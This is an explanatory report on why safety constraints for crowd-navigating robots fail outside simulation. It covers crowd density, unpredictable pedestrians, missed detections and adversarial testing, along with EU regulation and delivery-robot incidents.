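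EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers then, in principle, avoid a separate assessment under the AI Act. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German body that deals with safety standards, describes the change as contentious and proposed at short notice. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI increasingly does the work of mechanical safeguards, so a failure could kill or seriously injure someone. The new regulation does require protection consistent with the AI Act, whose own requirements for AI in products start on the same date in 2028. Whether workers lose protection will depend mainly on what the Commission writes.

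The 2026 regulation doesn't prescribe a verification method or a maximum violation rate for robots. Before the regulation was adopted, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers to base risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. Under that advice, a manufacturer that could show only a high success rate would be in a weak position. Of the 780 successful policies in Amir and colleagues' study, 752 could still drive into an obstacle they had room to avoid.

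## Why do constraints that hold in simulation fail around real people?

Proofs and trials cover only the conditions the designer assumed or tested, and most of those conditions come from a simulator. Real corridors can be more crowded, real people don't follow the simulator's model of walking, and the robot no longer receives their exact positions. Each of these is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and in use. Crowding mainly makes the robot enter people's personal space, while unexpected movement leads to collisions. If the robot fails to detect someone, it can break every constraint at once.

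### More people than in training

If the robot and each person are 0.6 m across and the robot must keep a surface gap of 0.5 m, nobody's centre may come within 1.1 m of the robot's. A circle of that radius covers 3.8 m². The original CrowdNav tests had about 0.1 people per square metre, so a circle of that size would contain 0.4 people on average, and a robot can usually keep it clear. At 2.33 people per square metre, it would contain nearly nine, so even a stationary robot would have people inside the limit.

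Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained policies in a simulated arena 3 m square with 11 to 16 people (1.22 to 1.78 per square metre) and tested them with up to 21 (2.33 per square metre). The highest test density is slightly above the two people per square metre they expect in a hospital corridor during a shift change. Their policy, PSS-Social, receives the positions and velocities of the people nearest the robot, sorted by distance, and a few summary figures, such as how many people are within certain distances. This input has the same length however many people are present. An extra reward term discourages the robot from entering people's intimate and personal zones.

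The table shows the percentage of 500 episodes in which the robot reached its goal without hitting anyone. LSTM-RL has a memory and receives the same information about neighbours as PSS-Social, but lacks the extra reward term. DS-RNN is an earlier crowd-navigation policy, and SARL is the best policy from the original CrowdNav paper. Unlike the learned policies, ORCA and the social force model had everyone's exact position and velocity.

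| | 11 people | 15 people | 17 people | 19 people | 21 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSS-Social | 96.2 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 86.4 |
| PSS-Social, no extra reward term | 95.8 | 95.6 | 92.6 | 88.0 | 79.6 |
| PSS-Social, no cap on neighbours | 96.2 | 94.8 | 25.4 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| LSTM-RL | 91.2 | 85.8 | 83.6 | 80.8 | 74.8 |
| DS-RNN | 43.6 | 36.2 | 28.2 | 22.0 | 12.0 |
| SARL | 47.0 | 34.0 | 28.0 | 16.6 | 9.8 |
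| ORCA | 95.2 | 92.8 | 87.8 | 83.6 | 74.8 |
| Social force model | 42.6 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 30.0 | 29.0 |

The full policy did best at every density beyond the training range. The abstract claims a lead of more than 60 percentage points over learned methods, which is true for DS-RNN and SARL, but LSTM-RL came within 12 points. DS-RNN and SARL also failed more than half the time with 11 people, a number they had trained with, so their scores with 21 people mostly show that they never learned the task.

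Removing the cap on neighbours made the policy's performance collapse as soon as the crowd outgrew the training range. During training, the input slots for a seventeenth or later person always held the same filler value. The software rescales each input according to how much it varied in training, so a real reading in one of these slots can become enormous. With up to 15 people, the scores with and without the cap are identical, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues removed it from an already trained policy. A robot with this flaw could pass every test with 16 people and fail with 17, for a reason unrelated to how people move.

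PSS-Social froze, meaning it moved below a low speed threshold, in less than 1% of time steps. ORCA froze more often as the crowd grew, though the paper plots its rates without listing them. According to the abstract, PSS-Social reached its goal in over 99% of episodes. With 21 people, only 86.4% of episodes were free of collisions, so in roughly one episode in eight the robot hit somebody and still reached its goal.

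These results don't show whether the robot kept out of people's personal space, because Zhang and colleagues report no measure of closeness other than collisions. Their reward function also reduces the penalty for closeness as the area around the robot fills up, so that penalties don't outweigh the incentive to reach the goal. With 21 people, the safe success rate was 86.4% with this scaling and 80.4% without it. Relaxing comfort to prevent collisions is probably the right priority, but a hospital that had asked for a fixed gap between the robot and people would not get one.

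Walls also leave a robot less room to avoid people. According to *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation*, CrowdNav++ left the area in 16% of its successful trips in the usual benchmark, which has no walls, and ORCA did so in 32%. The researchers then added walls and counted touching one as a collision. Even after retraining, CrowdNav++'s success rate fell from 87.0% without walls to 74.5% with them. Their own policy plans five velocities at a time and carries out only the first, and its success rate fell less, from 90.6% to 84.7%. The success rate of a version that planned a single velocity fell from 86.2% to 73.7%, so planning ahead seems to matter more when the robot can't go around the crowd.

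### People who don't follow the model

The 2025 follow-up to SoNIC, *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, presents a method that later work calls GenSafeNav. Its figures for the full method match those in the revised SoNIC paper, so the two papers are not independent evidence. In one test, among people walking in tight groups, the robot collided in 5.7% of episodes, about twice as often as in the familiar crowd. A version without error margins or a cost limit collided in 28.9%. GenSafeNav's average path grew from 24 to 30 m, presumably because the robot went around the groups.

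*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* later retested GenSafeNav under much harsher conditions, comparing it with the paper's own method, AECP, in three unfamiliar crowds. In the first, 11 or 12 people cross the robot's route from both sides at about 1.8 m/s, whereas people in training walked at up to 1.2 m/s. In the second, people from both sides merge into a narrow stretch of the route. In the third, three quarters of the people speed up partway through the episode, from 0.8 to 1.8 times their normal speed.

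| | GenSafeNav: collisions (%) | GenSafeNav: time in people's future paths (%) | AECP: collisions (%) | AECP: time in people's future paths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar crowd | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Crossing | 26.8 | 7.6 | 21.4 | 7.9 |
| Merging | 19.9 | 4.3 | 13.3 | 6.1 |
| Speeding up | 30.1 | 3.9 | 24.3 | 5.6 |

GenSafeNav's training limits intrusions into people's space on the assumption that fewer intrusions mean fewer collisions. That worked in the familiar crowd. When people sped up, the robot collided in 30% of episodes, eleven times as often as in the familiar crowd, yet a closely related measure, the time it spent in people's future paths, barely rose. A collision also ends the episode, which leaves less time for intrusions. A designer who monitored only intrusions could miss the problem.

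GenSafeNav's error margins also failed in the crossing crowd. They should contain a person's true position 90% of the time, and did in the original tests, but here they contained it 77% of the time one step ahead and 73% two steps ahead. Forty steps into the trip, the one-step figure was 52%. Adaptive conformal inference reaches its target only over the long run, and the software also caps each margin at 1 m. AECP's elliptical margins did somewhat better, at 81% and 79%. AECP also collided less in all three unfamiliar crowds, but spent more time in people's paths.

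One remedy is domain randomisation, which means varying the simulated people during training so that the policy doesn't depend on one kind of behaviour. *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Training Regimes for Social Robot Navigation* (2023) makes the case for training with several models of walking, and notes that SARL's designers had tested it in the same circle with five people in which it trained. Pohland, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation*, give each simulated person a degree of unpredictability ρ and mix random motion into their ORCA velocity:

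$$\mathbf a = (1-\rho)\,\mathbf a_{\text{ORCA}} + \rho\,\mathbf a_{\text{random}}$$

They raised the maximum ρ from 0 to 0.5 during training, because a policy that meets very erratic people from the start has trouble learning anything. They also added a network that estimates each person's ρ, and changed the reward to penalize the robot when its gap to a person falls below 0.2 + ρ metres. The robot then keeps 0.2 m from someone predictable and 0.7 m from someone with a ρ of 0.5. The table shows how SARL changed as they added each modification.

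| | Collided (%) | Ran out of time (%) | Time in personal space (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARL | 26 | 0 | 17.0 |
| With randomised training | 13 | 2 | 13.5 |
| With an estimate of ρ as well | 20 | 5 | 13.1 |
| With a gap that depends on ρ as well | 11 | 2 | 10.8 |

Randomised training alone halved the collision rate. It had less effect on intrusions into people's personal space, where even the full version spent over a tenth of its time. A larger fixed gap was no substitute, because policies trained with one often ran out of time.

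People who don't react to the robot are a particular problem, as the SoNIC tests showed. Vaglio and colleagues tested their policy only among people who could see the robot and react, so its 95.1% success rate doesn't apply to people who haven't noticed the robot, such as someone looking at a phone.

Real trials with uncooperative people are rare. In *Hierarchical Learning-Enhanced MPC for Safe Crowd Navigation with Heterogeneous Constraints* (2025), the experimenters asked three people not to yield to a robot in a corridor-like course with six obstacles. They ran each method 20 times and caution that the results are not strictly rigorous because nobody can reproduce exactly how the people walked. Even if a method had no collisions in 20 runs, its true collision rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

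A simulator can also register collisions that didn't happen in real life. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) built simulated encounters from 44 first-person walking videos filmed in 29 cities. A simulated robot that followed the path of the person filming hit a pedestrian in 21% of episodes and an obstacle in another 7%. The people filming surely didn't collide with pedestrians that often, so the reconstructed positions or the simulated body sizes must be inaccurate. The trained policy succeeded in 92.6% of episodes from new videos, but this doesn't show that it is safer than the people who filmed them.

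### One missed person, several broken constraints

If a robot's five constraints all rely on the same person detector, a single detection error can make all five fail. Suppose a person 2.5 m away walks straight towards the robot at 1.34 m/s while the robot moves at 1.0 m/s. The table uses the barrier function with α at 1 per second and the reaction and braking values from the stopping-distance table.

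| Constraint | If the robot doesn't detect the person | If the robot thinks the person is standing still |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a gap of 0.5 m | No limit on approach speed | Allows 2.0 m/s instead of 0.66 m/s |
| Leave room to stop | Requires no room | Requires 0.35 m instead of 1.15 m |
| Slow down within 1.2 m | Never applies | Applies correctly |
| Pass oncoming people on the right | Never applies | Never applies |
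| Signal the passing side early | Nobody to signal to | Robot expects over twice as much time as it has |

A robot that doesn't detect a person will still record that it met every constraint. A safety filter doesn't help if it uses the same detector as the policy. If the policy and the filter each failed in one encounter in 100 for unrelated reasons, they would fail together in one in 10,000, but if both fail because their shared detector misses someone, they fail together in one in 100. For independent protection, the robot needs a check that doesn't rely on recognising people, such as JESSI's limit on moving towards any surface in the lidar scan. That check may still prevent contact with a missed person, but it can't enforce the rules about comfort or passing side.

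Simulated benchmarks usually leave out the sensing errors that occur on real robots. On the real robot in the GenSafeNav paper, a low-cost lidar scanned about six times a second, and a pedestrian walks about 0.22 m between scans. To remove false detections, the software kept only tracks with a valid detection more than 90% of the time. This filter could also remove a partly hidden person who is detected in only eight out of ten scans. The researchers list missed detections as a limitation.

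A limited field of view can cause similar failures. The policy's view in *SNAP* (2026) is a 5 m by 5 m square centred on a robot 1.5 m long, so it extends only 1.75 m beyond the robot's front. By the separation formula, a robot moving at 1.0 m/s could not stop in time for someone running towards it at more than 2.3 m/s, because the runner would already be too close when they entered the square. In simulation, the policy's success rate fell from 82.0% with 10 people to 73.2% with 16, even though each person had over 30 m² of free space. Walking speed affected the success rate more than the number of people did, which *SNAP* attributes to the limited view.

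### Deliberate interference

Random variation tests a policy less severely than a person looking for its weaknesses would. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to beat others in competitive games. The successful attackers made seemingly random, uncoordinated movements and won because the victims responded badly to what they observed. Further training protected a victim against one attacker, but the researchers could then train another to beat it. If the same is true of navigation, adding known kinds of troublemaker to the simulated crowd will not be enough to protect a robot against new ones.

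*Using Collision Momentum in Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Adversarial Pedestrian Modeling* (2023) uses simulated pedestrians to search for failures in automated vehicles. The pedestrian's reward includes the collision's momentum, so the search favours severe crashes over light contact. A designer could use the same idea to find a delivery robot's most dangerous failures.

Someone could also interfere with the robot's sensors. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) shows that even policies that are optimal under their constraints are vulnerable when observations are deliberately altered. One likely reason is that a policy that maximises reward tends to use up all the violations it is allowed, as SoNIC's did, so it has no margin for a false reading.

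None of these studies tested a robot in a corridor or on a pavement, so they don't show how often a robot would violate its constraints there. The time limit is probably the easiest constraint for a person to make the robot break deliberately, since a robot that must keep its distance has to stop for anyone who stands in a narrow passage.

### Whose comfort did researchers measure?

The volunteers in Jafari's and Goyal's hallway studies were mostly young adults, and neither study gives separate results for children, wheelchair users or blind people. If 2% of a population use wheelchairs, a random sample of 32 people has about an even chance of including no wheelchair users. A limit on the average may also fail to protect these groups, because a robot allowed to make 5% of people uncomfortable could meet that limit while making every wheelchair user uncomfortable.

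We can work out which constraints are likely to fail for different groups of people. At a robot speed of 1.0 m/s, the separation distance is 2.15 m for a child running at 3 m/s, compared with 1.31 m for a brisk adult. A wheelchair user can't step sideways to make room. Ankle-height lidar also lends itself to detectors that look for pairs of walking legs, and these may not recognise a wheelchair user.

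A blind pedestrian can't see the robot swerve. In the observer model, this is like an infinite λ, so no amount of exaggeration would raise their confidence above what it was before the robot moved. They would need a sound or some other nonvisual signal.

Passing customs differ between countries. Videos from 29 cities offer more variety than data from a single laboratory, but if they mix places where people keep left with places where people keep right, a policy trained on them might not learn to pass on a consistent side.

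### Injuries and complaints on pavements

NJDOT BPRC, the bicycle and pedestrian resource centre of New Jersey's transport department, describes an October 2025 collision in Jersey City between a cyclist and an Uber Eats delivery robot operated with the robotics company Avride. The collision happened in an on-street bike lane and left the cyclist with a concussion and a broken collarbone. The robot appeared to leave the scene immediately, but a bystander stopped it. A May 2026 news report said the injured man planned to sue.

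NJDOT BPRC doesn't cite an official investigation or give the cause of the collision or the type of software that steered the robot, so the reported injury isn't evidence that a learned policy failed. Avride's robots in Jersey City weigh up to 55 pounds (25 kg) and travel at up to 5 mph (2.2 m/s). At that speed, the separation formula requires 3.4 m for a brisk walker and 7.6 m for a cyclist approaching at 5 m/s. The simulated crowds used to test GenSafeNav and PSS-Social contained only pedestrians.

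Robots also stop where people need to pass. NJDOT BPRC shows a robot waiting at a kerb ramp blocked by an illegally parked vehicle while it checks whether its route is still possible.

NJDOT BPRC cites two CBS News reports about delivery robots in other cities. In September 2025, a man with cerebral palsy in West Hollywood voiced concerns after a collision with one. In November 2025, hundreds of Chicago residents signed a petition to pause a robot delivery pilot over safety concerns. The petition is evidence that residents felt unsafe, which matters for a comfort constraint, but it doesn't show how often the robots hit anyone.

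Calculating a violation rate from cases like these requires knowing how many trips the robots made and which incidents went unreported. NJDOT BPRC lists inconsistent incident reporting as one of the gaps in current regulation, along with unclear expectations for how delivery robots should behave in shared spaces. To compare a robot's record on the street with its results in simulation, a city would have to require operators to report every trip and collision.
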